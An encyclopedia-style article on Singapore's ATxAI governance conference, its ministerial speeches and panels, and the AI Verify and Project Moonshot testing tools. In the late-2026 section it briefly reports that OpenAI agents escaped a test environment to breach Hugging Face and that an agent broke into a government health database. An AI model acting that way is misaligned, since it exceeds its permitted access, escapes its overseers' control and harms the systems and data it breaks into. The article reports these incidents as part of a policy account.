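# ATxAI, the AI conference at Asia Tech x Singapore

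## What ATxAI was and when it ran

ATxAI, short for Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence, was a half-day conference on AI governance in Singapore. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran it as part of its annual technology event, Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG). Records exist for four editions, one a year from 2021 to 2024. Each brought together ministers, officials, company executives and researchers for panels on how to keep AI systems safe and accountable. Each also included a slot for companies or officials to show how they put safety and accountability principles into practice.

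IMDA both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital and media sectors. It administers licences, issues codes of practice and works to build up the digital economy, according to its *Asia Tech x Singapore Turns Five* (2025). Denise Wong, an IMDA assistant chief executive who sat on a panel in 2024, likewise develops governance for AI and data and promotes industry's adoption of AI, according to the speaker notes in IMDA's *ATxAI* (2024). She is also deputy commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces Singapore's data protection law and co-organised the first three editions of the conference.

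The organisers aimed the conference largely at business. One stated goal of the first edition was to give insight into the value of AI governance to industry, and the opening panel discussed whether strong governance always means compliance and cost, according to the programme, Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxAI Conference* (2021).

The conference's subject was AI governance, which covers the laws, guidelines, standards and company practices meant to keep AI systems safe and accountable. Singapore has relied on voluntary guidance, an early example being its 2019 Model AI Governance Framework. Fong (2023), in *Launch of the Global AI Verify Foundation at ATxSummit 2023*, describes the framework as a way for organisations to put ethical principles into practice throughout the deployment of an AI system.

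AI assurance is the narrower task of testing and checking an AI system so that people other than its maker have grounds to trust it. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Tech Talk*, the notice for a talk at the 2026 summit, mentions some of the faults that testers look for: hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), safety failures, data leaks and openings for misuse. It also lists conditions for a credible test, which must fit the context of use, be transparent, allow independent verification and stay up to date. For example, if a bank's governance policy requires its lending model to treat applicants fairly, an outside firm can provide assurance by measuring whether the model does so. The early ATxAI programmes mostly used the phrase "trustworthy AI", but the 2022 edition already had a session on how to validate companies' claims about their systems.

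### The four editions

The dates and hours of the first three editions come from notices by the co-organiser, PDPC: *ATxAI Conference 2021* (2021), *ATxAI Conference 2022* (2022) and *ATxAI Conference 2023* (2023). The session counts below come from the programmes: the 2021 one already mentioned, Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxAI 2022* (2022) and *ATxAI 2023* (2023), and IMDA's page for 2024. Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, was the guest of honour every year.

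| Date | Hours | Venue | Organisers | Sessions besides the opening address | Guest of honour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2021 | 2:00–6:30 pm | Webinar | IMDA, PDPC, National University of Singapore | 3 panels, 1 company showcase | Josephine Teo |
| 1 June 2022 | 2:00–6:30 pm | No venue in the PDPC notice | IMDA, PDPC | 3 panels, 1 company showcase | Josephine Teo |
| 7 June 2023 | 9:00 am–12:30 pm | Capella Singapore, and online | IMDA, PDPC | 2 panels, 1 company showcase, 1 fireside chat | Josephine Teo |
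| 31 May 2024 | 9:00 am–12:10 pm | Capella Singapore | IMDA | 1 keynote, 3 panels, 1 tool demonstration | Josephine Teo |

The conference lasted four and a half hours in 2021 and 2022, and a little over three hours in 2024.

For 2023 and 2024, some official figures disagree with the programmes. The later accounts come from the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore launched at the 2023 edition to develop open-source tools for testing AI. The Foundation's *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2023* (2023) reports four panels, an industry showcase and a fireside chat (an informal conversation on stage). The archived programme has two panels, the showcase and the chat, and the Foundation's account describes only those four sessions. Someone probably mistook the total number of sessions for the number of panels. The Foundation's figure of 19 speakers matches the programme if the three moderators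 are added to the 16 people listed as speakers.

The mismatch for 2024 is smaller. AI Verify Foundation's *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2024* (2024) lists 17 speakers across three panels, while IMDA's programme lists 18, six on each panel. The count of 17 may leave out Ong Chen Hui of IMDA, who moderated the last panel, though a late withdrawal would also explain the difference. The minister, the keynote speaker and the official who demonstrated the testing tool bring the names on the 2024 programme to 21.

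### From a side event to the summit

In 2021 ATxAI was part of ATxPlus, a segment of ATxSG that IMDA (2021) meant for deeper discussion of particular topics. The only other event in ATxPlus was the FutureChina Global Forum, which the organisation Business China held on 12 July. ATxSG was new that year and ran from 13 to 16 July. The main summit, ATxSummit, was a separate segment, the invitation-only "apex event" on 13 July. ATxEnterprise held the trade shows for broadcasting, telecommunications and satellites, and ATxImpact was for start-ups and for women in technology.

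By 2023 the conference had become part of ATxSummit, according to the AI Verify Foundation. The PDPC billed that year's edition as the "global flagship conference on AI governance". The summit now had a plenary day on 6 June, which IMDA's *ATxSummit Plenary* (2023) describes as an invitation-only conference under ATxSummit. ATxAI followed the next morning. In 2024 IMDA called ATxAI a "signature conference of ATxSummit".

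These descriptions come from the organiser, so they are weak evidence of the conference's standing. The change of setting is stronger evidence, because the conference began as a webinar held the day after the summit and later moved to the summit's own venue, Capella Singapore on Sentosa Island. Lithuania's prime minister, Ingrida Šimonytė, gave the keynote in 2024, but senior foreign politicians had attended before, as the first edition drew ministers from France and the United Arab Emirates.

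On 29 May 2024, two days before ATxAI, the national programme AI Singapore and the Digital Trust Centre held an invitation-only research symposium on AI governance and safety, also at Capella. Lam Kwok Yan of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) spoke at both events, according to NTU's *ATx SG 2024 AI Governance and Research Symposium + CNA Interview* (2024). The symposium dealt with research questions, such as how "safe AI" differs from "responsible AI", while ATxAI had a wider range of participants and spent much of its time on policy and company practice.

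### Format and access

The format hardly changed in four years. Teo opened the conference, panels of roughly four to seven people filled most of the time, and one session covered practice. The 2024 timetable allotted 20 minutes to the minister, 20 to the keynote and 45 to each panel. It left 15 minutes between the first two panels, where the running order lists the tool demonstration. The last panel ended with audience questions.

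The practical session changed the most, shifting from companies describing their own methods to presentations of the government's tools. In 2022 it was a discussion among Meta, the banks DBS and Standard Chartered, and X0PA.AI, a smaller AI firm. In 2023 the three presenters, from IBM, UBS and Singapore Airlines, had all tried AI Verify, Singapore's own testing toolkit. In 2024 there was no company showcase. Instead, Thomas Tay, who oversees IMDA's AI governance products, demonstrated Project Moonshot, a new toolkit for testing large language models.

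Many of the speakers returned. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony was on the program in all four years. Ong Chen Hui moderated a panel in each of the last three, and Stefan Schnorr, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, took part in 2022 and 2024. That is a fair amount of continuity for a conference with fewer than twenty people on its panels. Some of the same people discussed AI governance there both before and after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

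Access varied by year. The first edition was online only, and the 2023 edition was hybrid, with an in-person audience at Capella. The PDPC posted registration links for the first edition and for those in 2022 and 2023. IMDA's page for 2024 gives no terms of admission, but in-person attendance at ATxSummit was by invitation the year before and the year after, so the same rule very probably applied to ATxAI once it became part of the summit. At least one panellist in 2024, Elizabeth Kelly of the US AI Safety Institute, joined by video. The AI Verify Foundation posted recordings of the 2023 and 2024 panels, so people without an invitation could watch them afterwards.

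There is no known official count of ATxAI's audience. The Foundation called both later editions "packed". Fong, writing for the Singapore office of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, put attendance at the whole 2023 summit at over 2,500, in person and online. ATxAI's audience must have been only part of that total.

### After 2024

ATxAI may have had a fifth edition in 2025. Asia Tech x Singapore's *One Flagship Event at Two Venues* (2025) has three entries under ATxSummit: a plenary on 28 May, "ATxAI: 29 May 2025", and a Spotlight on Women and Youth in Tech, also on 29 May. So the organisers gave ATxAI a 2025 date at some point, but the entry lists no hours, speakers or sessions.

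The other pages for that year describe a different arrangement. IMDA's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025* (2025) has agendas for Day 1 and Day 2 and a list of "Village" events, but does not mention ATxAI. Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxSummit 2025* (2025) describes only plenary sessions and closed meetings for governments and companies. *Asia Tech x Singapore return with 5th edition* (Bhaskar, 2025), published three weeks before the event, also describes two days of plenaries. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Village Events* (2025) includes a research symposium and a forum on AI assurance among the side events, but not ATxAI.

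The events of 29 May 2025 also support this conclusion. Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, gave a speech that day about testing AI applications, a topic that would have suited ATxAI. The published text, *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2* (Tan, 2025), places the speech in the general summit programme and does not use the name ATxAI. An account of the summit distributed by PR Newswire mentions a panel on women in technology, the other topic with its own entry for 29 May.

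The most likely explanation is that IMDA first planned separate conferences for the second day and then merged them into a two-day plenary, while the venue page still showed the earlier plan. This is an inference, as these pages contain no announcement that ATxAI had ended and no reason for dropping the name. Part of the programme at Capella on 29 May could still have been called ATxAI.

Even the stray ATxAI entry is missing for 2026. PR Newswire's *ATxSummit 2026 Brings Global Leaders to Singapore to Chart AI's Future* (2026) gave the dates of the sixth summit as 20 and 21 May, and Asia Tech x Singapore divided it into two parts, the Plenary and the Village. The opening-day programme in Asia Tech x Singapore's *Agenda* runs from 9 am to 6 pm and includes sessions on AI agents, robots and scientific discovery, but no ATxAI session. The summit still covered governance. IMDA's *Asia Tech x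 Singapore 2026* (2026) listed "practical governance models" as one of six themes, and a fifteen-minute talk dealt with assurance. The testing community also held its own gathering that week under a different name, the AI Assurance Exchange, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) consists of ATxSummit, ATxEnterprise and ATxInspire, a year-round series of talks. The next ATxSG is scheduled for 26 to 28 May 2027.

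## What the governance panels and keynotes argued

Josephine Teo's four opening addresses make up one policy argument, which began with commerce and which she extended each year. In *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, Teo (2021) said that Singapore's information, communications and media sector had grown by 4.8% in 2020 while the whole economy shrank by 5.4%. She warned that a lack of trust would eventually hold that growth back, because victims of data breaches, hacking and identity theft no longer knew whom to trust online, and people were starting to distrust AI as well. She also called trust a value worth upholding in itself, but her announcements mostly aimed to make businesses and consumers confident enough to use digital services.

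The 2022 speech dealt more directly with AI. Even engineers often cannot explain how a system reaches its output, and a system trained on unrepresentative data may treat some groups unfairly. Teo (2022), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, said that governance should help people use AI safely and ethically, not inhibit its use. With AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit launched a week earlier, the owner of a system declares a performance benchmark and tests the system against it. Each company therefore sets its own benchmark, though Teo hoped that the toolkit's users would eventually agree on common ones.

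At the 2023 conference, held after ChatGPT's release, Minister Josephine Teo compared safeguards for AI to the brakes, speed limits and seatbelts that give people confidence on the road (Teo, 2023). She added that effective safeguards would take time and research to discover. The same day, IMDA and the AI company Aicadium released a discussion paper on the main concerns about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content.

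Meanwhile the government kept extending its Model AI Governance Framework, which remained guidance throughout. By 2021 it had a self-assessment guide and company case studies, and by 2022 it had a second edition, alongside separate guidelines for finance and healthcare. On 30 May 2024, at the opening of ATxSummit, Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat announced a version for generative AI, with nine dimensions for policymakers to consider together.

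### Why Singapore had no overarching AI law

Teo defended that choice the next morning. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) Conference*, Teo (2024) said Singapore had no overarching AI law and "no immediate plans" for one. Existing laws cover some of the harms. Officials can issue correction notices for fake news, whether written by a person or a machine. Fair-employment guidelines, and workplace fairness legislation that was still to come, would hold employers accountable for biased hiring software however the bias arose.

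She argued that in other cases, amending a law is more efficient than writing a new one. Her example was sextortion, in which someone threatens to distribute intimate images of a victim. A deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) can cause the same distress as a real photograph, so the government added an offence to the Penal Code that applies to both.

Teo described three sets of tools for governing AI: laws and regulations, research into the risks and how to reduce them, and practical guidance and testing tools. She expected the research to provide evidence for better laws later. When manufacturers first sold cars to the masses, she said, nobody understood all the risks or knew all the ways to reduce them.

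Teo's examples show that Singapore was, as she put it, not defenceless, but they do not show that existing law was enough. A correction notice, a claim against an employer and a prosecution all come after the damage, and Teo herself said that preventing harm through good design was quite another matter. For prevention she relied mainly on research and guidance, which do not oblige developers to do anything.

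The hiring example was the weakest. More than two years later, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information was still calling the Workplace Fairness Act "upcoming" in a parliamentary reply (MDDI, 2026). Teo also said that many employers did not yet intend to use AI for recruitment because they worried about bias. That is reassuring only while they hold off, and later in the same speech she praised X0PA.ai, a local start-up that sells software for picking job applicants.

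The law on fake news soon needed an addition too. Lim, a legal academic at Singapore Management University, writes in the August 2026 assessment *Assurance as Infrastructure* that the law could not squarely deal with deepfakes of election candidates. In late 2024, Parliament passed a ban on these, confined to election advertising, in about five weeks. The coverage Teo had described did have a gap, but she had also said that new legislation on deepfakes was coming, and the speed of the fix supports her preference for narrow laws.

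Her case for waiting on research is harder to judge because it has no end date. In July 2026 she said the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). If new kinds of system keep arriving before researchers understand the last kind, the time for a law may never come. A defender could reply that a law drafted around the chatbots of 2024 would have suited the agents of 2026 badly. But the history of cars does not clearly favour waiting, since governments set speed limits and licensed drivers decades before they required seatbelts.

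### The research pledge and the Digital Trust Centre

In 2021 Teo pledged that the government would spend S$50 million over five years on digital trust research, covering privacy-preserving data analysis, digital identity, and product testing and auditing. At the 2022 conference she launched the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University to carry out the research.

IMDA and the National Research Foundation funded the centre. According to IMDA (2022), its four tasks were to support research, help companies turn it into products, run a test environment for data sharing, and train 100 researchers. Its first international project, with the Montreal centre CEIMIA, was on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data without exposing it.

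By May 2024 the government had designated the centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The centre already existed, so the S$50 million was not a budget for AI safety alone. Teo described the centre's work at that point as research on AI testing and evaluation, along with data safety. MLCommons (2025), an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, listed Lam Kwok Yan as executive director of both the centre and the institute.

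The new title brought Singapore into an international network of such institutes. At the network's first meeting, in November 2024, delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They also ran a joint evaluation of models in several languages.

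### Explainability and bias (2021)

V.K. Rajah, chairman of Singapore's advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data, moderated the 2021 opening panel, on the business value of governance. According to Erinne Ong's article for IMDA, *The building blocks of trustworthy AI*, the speakers agreed that ethics guidelines help companies deliver reliable products and that time spent building trust "is not a liability". Ong reports no disagreement, which is unsurprising because a regulator organised the conference for industry.

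Another panel, moderated by Liu Feng-Yuan of the AI company Basis.AI, discussed explainability, the ability to show how a system used data to reach a decision. Shameek Kundu of the software firm Truera said that an explanation for customers has to balance the technical detail of the model against a simpler account they can act on. He wanted regulators to focus on outcomes because the technology would change. Teo's examples three years later rested on the same principle. But a rejected loan applicant rarely sees how the lender treated everyone else, so without some explanation the applicant may never learn that the outcome was unfair.

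Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google spoke about protecting AI from misuse. Google was developing federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while each keeps its own raw data. He said technical fixes would not be enough and that the whole industry needed much higher standards for private and secure computing.

On bias, Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton described a facial recognition system that was trained on images of a single ethnicity and failed to identify anyone else, a fault that better data could fix. Agüera y Arcas gave a harder example. When he once searched Google for "physicist", the first 100 results were all pictures of men, partly because Google ranks results using feedback from users. Someone has to decide whether the results should show equal numbers of men and women or match the field, where women make up 20 to 30%, before a test can measure how far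 the results are from that target. The panellists concluded that algorithms mostly reflect and reinforce existing biases in society, and they called for more diverse teams and better public education.

### Compatibility between national approaches (2022)

Countries may choose different targets, so a company that sells in several of them could have to prove its system's fairness several times. The first panel of 2022 was about this problem. Asia Tech x Singapore's programme listed two questions for it: what was happening internationally to put trustworthy AI into practice, and how industry, governments and international organisations could make their efforts compatible.

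Rajah moderated again. The speakers were Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission, Andrew Wyckoff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Howard Wang of the online retailer Lazada. The Commission had already proposed the binding law that became the EU's AI Act, while Singapore had just released a toolkit for voluntary self-assessment. In her speech that day, Teo's answer to this difference was to align Singapore's frameworks with others through bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations.

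Four years later the problem was still unsolved. Lim argues that an evaluation done in Singapore is of little use unless other countries accept it. Work to align Singapore's frameworks with US standards was under way by then. But if rules diverge within Southeast Asia, companies there will face duplicate audits, and testing will become another cost.

### Responsibility and training data (2023)

Generative AI raised the question of who should answer for a system's mistakes. The second panel of 2023 wanted clear responsibilities for developers, who train the models, and deployers, who build them into products or use them, the AI Verify Foundation reported. The speakers also debated whether developers exploit artists and violate privacy by training models on material that people put online without expecting such use. Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum's Centre for Trustworthy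 Technology cited recent US case law that favoured creators who could prove a commercial loss.

Teng's *Navigating the perilous road of Generative AI* quotes Ansgar Koene of the accounting firm EY, who spoke at the summit that week, on one reason the line between developer and deployer is hard to draw. Koene compared generative AI to a vehicle that might serve as a bicycle, a car or a truck. The regulator cannot tell in advance which it will be, or therefore which rules to apply. That favours putting duties on the deployer, who knows how the system will be used.

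Firth-Butterfield gave an example that supports the opposite view, in which a hurried emergency doctor gets a wrong diagnosis from a language model. She asked whether the doctor or the people who trained the model would be liable, and what incentive developers have to improve plainly wrong answers if they carry no liability for them. Her point is strong because a hospital can check a model's answers but can do little about how the developer trained it.

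The panel's one unanimous conclusion was that developers should be more open about their training data, how their models work and what people should or should not use them for. This would help deployers choose a suitable model, but it would not settle who pays when the model fails.

### Deepfakes, culture and open models (2024)

The first panel of 2024 was called "That's Not Taylor Swift". Stefan Schnorr of Germany's digital ministry warned that deepfakes erode trust in democratic processes. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said the public did not understand how deepfakes affect people's decisions. The speakers supported digital signatures and provenance technologies, which record where content came from, but thought no single measure would be enough. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft offered the AI Elections Accord, signed at that year's Munich Security Conference, as a model for collective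 action. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony wanted countries to move from dialogue to action.

The last panel was about cooperation on the science of AI safety. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024), said that the national institutes had to collaborate to do meaningful work on safety. Other speakers described the limits of a common approach. Lin Yonghua and Akiko Murakami said that China and Japan had needed their own language models, and extra work to fit them to local sensitivities. Petri Myllymäki criticised an interim UN report on AI governance for overlooking culture, in which he included language, values and norms.

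Lam Kwok Yan, head of the centre that had just become Singapore's safety institute, argued for open-source models as a starting point for organisations that cannot afford to train their own. Anyone can download and adapt these models. A drawback of openness came up indirectly when the audience joined in.

### Do voluntary benchmarks deter bad actors?

One attendee asked how anyone would enforce voluntary benchmarks and restrictions, and whether they deterred bad actors. Kelly said that her American institute's guidance was not legally binding, but that industry had substantially complied out of a collaborative spirit. The moderator, Ong Chen Hui of IMDA, closed the session by saying that AI governance extends beyond legislation, and that voluntary commitment is just as important and effective in driving innovation in AI safety. Both replies come from the AI Verify Foundation's summary.

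Kelly described companies that wanted to cooperate and Ong was talking about innovation, so neither reply addressed bad actors. Teo gave a better answer in October 2026, in posts that Chee (2026) reported in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*. She wrote that the leading AI companies' safeguards are important but insufficient, because malicious users can run openly available models themselves and bypass safeguards more easily. Her remedy was mostly stronger cyberdefence. A binding rule for developers would not stop someone who already has a downloaded model either, though it might affect which models developers release.

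Donald Trump's re-election was on many minds when the network met in November 2024, according to Axios' *AI's global safety dance* (2024), although Kelly told the outlet that members of Congress from both parties had voted to fund her institute. She left in February 2025, and that June the US Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department kept the voluntary testing agreements with developers but shifted the institute's focus to national security risks and American competitiveness. Cooperation had therefore depended partly on an agency whose purpose a new administration could change within months.

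### Singapore's position by late 2026

According to Lim, Singapore still had no overarching AI law in August 2026 and no immediate plans for one, but the official wording had become a little more open to legislation. *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment* (Galvez, 2026) reports that Teo announced an update to the national AI strategy on 20 May 2026. The update included a promise to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective".

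In July Alex Yeo, a member of parliament, asked which risks would justify regulation and whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, for instance in employment. MDDI replied that the need for regulation depends on how an organisation uses the technology, the nature of the harm and whether existing measures work. The ministry did not name a threshold or commit to requiring human oversight.

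In his assessment, Lim mainly defends this approach. He argues that it is only partly voluntary, because the guidance supplements laws that the authorities enforce. The Monetary Authority of Singapore imposed S$27.45 million in penalties on nine financial institutions in July 2025, and by early 2026 officials had issued four directives to Meta, Apple and Google under a law against online crime. Guidance can also become a requirement when customers or insurers insist on it. Lim adds that a small, open economy cannot use its own laws to change how companies build the most advanced models.

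He also acknowledges that the approach cannot cover every risk. Sector regulators can supervise a bank or clinic that uses AI, but a fault in the underlying model or an AI-enabled cyberattack from abroad may involve no deployer in Singapore for them to supervise.

Incidents roughly like this became public in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health database. Teo wrote that month that AI would "in time to come" need something like the thousands of standards and regulations in civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). At the UN, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan raised the idea of a framework convention on AI safeguards. Singapore also joined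 a declaration calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced models instead of corporate self-regulation (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

So the government now supports international binding rules for these models, while its domestic approach has changed little. The two positions are compatible if Lim is right about the limits of a small country's laws. But at least for the most advanced models, the declaration is hard to reconcile with Ong's view in 2024 that voluntary commitment is just as effective.

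In October Alex Yam, a member of parliament, asked whether AI developers had to notify Singapore's authorities promptly of incidents, since OpenAI had waited weeks before alerting Australia. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, replied that Singapore welcomed companies taking responsibility and would keep reviewing its incident-reporting rules. He cited no such duty in AsiaOne's account, *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). Three weeks later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

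In November another member, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a national registry where people could verify an AI agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. Jasmin Lau, also a senior minister of state, supported the aim. But she said in AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) that the government would first work with industry and build on emerging standards, then assess whether it needed a registry.

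## The testing tools launched and shown at ATxAI

ATxAI had no testing tool to show in 2021, but Teo said in her opening address that Singapore was developing testing and certification programmes because organisations and regulators were struggling to verify AI systems objectively. She promised a "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough features for early users to try, and said Singapore would explore how to fit it to other countries' emerging rules.

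The company showcase that afternoon illustrated the need for one, because the audience had no way to check the companies' claims. Arul describes the session in *Putting trustworthy AI at the forefront and in practice*. Taiger, an AI firm based in Singapore, said it used explainable models and quickly deleted data it no longer needed. Visa said it tried to tailor its explanations to the people who would use its models' recommendations. Norberto de Andrade of Facebook, whose programmes tried out draft legal text and guidelines, called defining principles "the easy part". Tan Kuan Pern of UCARE.AI, a local AI firm, thought industry could lead on rules for each sector up to a point, after which the government or an independent panel should step in.

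### The launch of AI Verify (2022)

Teo launched the promised product, AI Verify, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, on 25 May 2022, the date on IMDA's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). On 1 June, she presented it at ATxAI and invited companies to join an international pilot. Her 2022 address and IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), issued on the day of the conference, both place the launch at Davos, although she placed it at ATx in a 2025 speech.

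Ten companies had tested the product or commented on it before the launch, according to MDDI. The ten included all four companies in the 2022 showcase on validating companies' claims, so the organisers had chosen speakers who already knew the product.

Companies used this first version to test themselves, and it did not include the certification that Teo had mentioned in 2021. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, listed independent testers and certification bodies among the things Singapore still needed.

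### How AI Verify works

AI Verify tests conventional models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, such as a person's income. A company first supplies the files needed for the test. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide*, which covers a later version of the software, lists these as the model, a set of test cases, the correct answers for those cases, and background data that represent the wider population. The software runs on the company's own computers, so the company does not have to give its model or data to anyone.

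The toolkit then runs technical tests for explainability, robustness and fairness. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows the results for a mock model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default.

The explainability test estimates how much each input contributes to the model's predictions and ranks the inputs. The mock lending model had eight inputs, including income, age, gender and race. The advice under the chart covers how much of this information to share with customers and others, but does not warn about using race in a lending model.

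To test robustness, the toolkit alters the test cases in ways intended to change the model's predictions, then compares the model's accuracy before and after. The mock model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. The report concludes that the model may not be robust and suggests adding noise to the training data, but does not mention that the original 50% was no better than chance.

For the fairness test, the company picks a sensitive attribute, in this case gender, and uses a decision tree to choose suitable metrics. One metric in the sample is the false discovery rate, which is, for example, the share of applicants predicted to default who would have repaid. The rate differed between the two gender groups by 0.04 for one predicted outcome and 0.01 for the other. Ideally the gap is close to zero, but the company decides how large a gap to accept.

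Alongside the tests, the company fills in a checklist about its procedures. The 2022 version covered eight principles, and the 2023 version added security, data governance, and social and environmental well-being, for a total of 11. The items include whether the company has told the people concerned that its product uses AI and whether it has checked a supplier's claims about accuracy. The company answers yes, no or not applicable to each item, and a yes means it has documents as evidence. The mock company answered yes to 32 of the 85 items, no to 29 and not applicable to 24.

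The toolkit combines everything into a report, which explains the risk behind each gap and recommends a response. The sample report's summary shows three out of three tests "successfully run", which means only that the software finished them. A hurried reader could mistake this for a pass, although the model lost about half its accuracy in one of the tests. AI Verify has no pass mark, as the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) makes clear.

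### What a good result does not prove

According to MDDI, the government said at the launch that AI Verify does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias.

Another weakness is that the owner makes most of the choices that determine the result. It selects the test cases and fairness metrics, sets the benchmark and answers the checklist. A lender could find almost equal false discovery rates for men and women and still turn down far more women, because that metric does not compare rejection rates. It could also test the model on cases that resemble the training data more than they resemble its real customers. An outsider would need to examine those choices before relying on the report. The Foundation's later *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists external auditors among its intended users, but an owner can complete the process without one.

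At the 2024 conference, Teo overstated what the tool can do when she said that X0PA.AI used it "to ensure that their AI systems are free from bias". A fairness test can reveal some kinds of bias, but it cannot rule out all of them. She was more accurate earlier in the speech, when she called AI Verify imperfect but useful for filling the gap between worrying and acting. Even a self-assessment can be useful to a customer or a board, because an honest report lists the company's shortcomings.

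### The AI Verify Foundation (2023)

By the third edition, over 50 companies had shown interest in AI Verify. In *Transcript of Speech by Minister for Communications and Information Mrs Josephine Teo*, Teo (2023) announced that Singapore would open-source the code and launch the AI Verify Foundation to develop it. Outside programmers could then inspect the code and add their own tests, and audit firms could build the toolkit into their services.

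The Foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, according to Abdullah (2024), in *S’pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, a copy of the official release, lists seven premier members that would set the Foundation's strategic direction: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, the AI centre of the state investment firm Temasek. More than 50 general members also joined at the start, including Adobe, DBS, Meta and Singapore Airlines. The Foundation's other tasks were to provide neutral ground for sharing ideas and to promote AI testing through education.

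Six of the seven premier members were technology companies, some of which sell systems that the Foundation's tools might test. They had expertise that a regulator would struggle to hire, but also an interest in tests that their products could pass. *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA* (Chia, 2023) reports that Kathy Baxter of Salesforce saw the Foundation as a way to avoid leaving decisions to "the same handful of individuals". That description fits the general membership better than the premier group.

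IMDA's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024) reports that the Foundation's membership had doubled to over 120 by May 2024, when Amazon Web Services and Dell joined as premier members. The Foundation had also compared AI Verify's requirements with ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and was combining the toolkit with one from Singapore's financial regulator.

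### IBM, UBS and Singapore Airlines

According to the AI Verify Foundation, Anup Kumar of IBM said at the 2023 showcase that AI Verify had produced a performance report on a credit-risk model in 15 minutes. He compared the experience to "eating your recipe" because the toolkit used several of IBM's own open-source tools.

Fifteen minutes is short enough for a company to repeat the tests each time it changes a model. But the time doesn't show how fair or robust IBM's model was, and IBM would still have had to prepare its data and gather evidence for the checklist. IBM was a premier member and had supplied some of the code, so its praise is weak evidence of quality. Its criticism is more informative. In the AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify*, IBM thought all three technical tests could benefit from an international effort because the underlying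 science was still at an early stage.

UBS used the toolkit to review how the bank develops AI internally and tested a model that predicts income. Helen Wang of UBS said the checklist was comprehensive and that non-technical staff could generate a report with a single click. The report's explanations helped them see possible bias.

Singapore Airlines tried AI Verify on Joey, a human resources chatbot it had built, according to AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*. Patrick Chua said the airline had changed its development process as a result, bringing in AI principles at different stages. The technical tests suited the IBM and UBS models better than a question-answering chatbot, so the airline probably benefited mainly from the checklist. If so, its pilot is the best evidence of the three that AI Verify changed how a company works, although that evidence is the company's own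 account.

### The 2023 panel on evaluating generative AI

When Singapore opened AI Verify to the public, it could not test generative AI, the subject of that morning's first panel. Michael Sellitto, then Anthropic's interim head of policy, said that good ways to evaluate models were lacking. He called for companies, governments, universities and civil society to develop rigorous, repeatable evaluations. Baxter and Yan Shuicheng of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) pointed out that judging generated content is partly subjective. Two people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is offensive, but not about whether a loan has defaulted.

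Michael Zeller of Temasek wanted independent third parties to evaluate models on agreed metrics. AI Verify required neither third-party evaluation nor agreed metrics, but Zeller praised the Foundation as a critical first step. Baxter argued that companies should share what they know about ethics and security instead of treating it as a competitive advantage. Chia reported that on the next panel, Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology said guidance on verifying these models was needed immediately.

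### Project Moonshot (2024)

A year later, on 31 May 2024, Teo launched Project Moonshot, Singapore's tool for generative AI. It applies AI Verify's approach to large language models and the applications that companies build on them. It was an open beta, an unfinished version that anyone could try. Thomas Tay of IMDA demonstrated it later that morning.

Tay told Abdullah that a company connects Moonshot to its application and chooses from ready-made criteria. This suits deployers, which often rent access to a model and do not have the model file that AI Verify needs.

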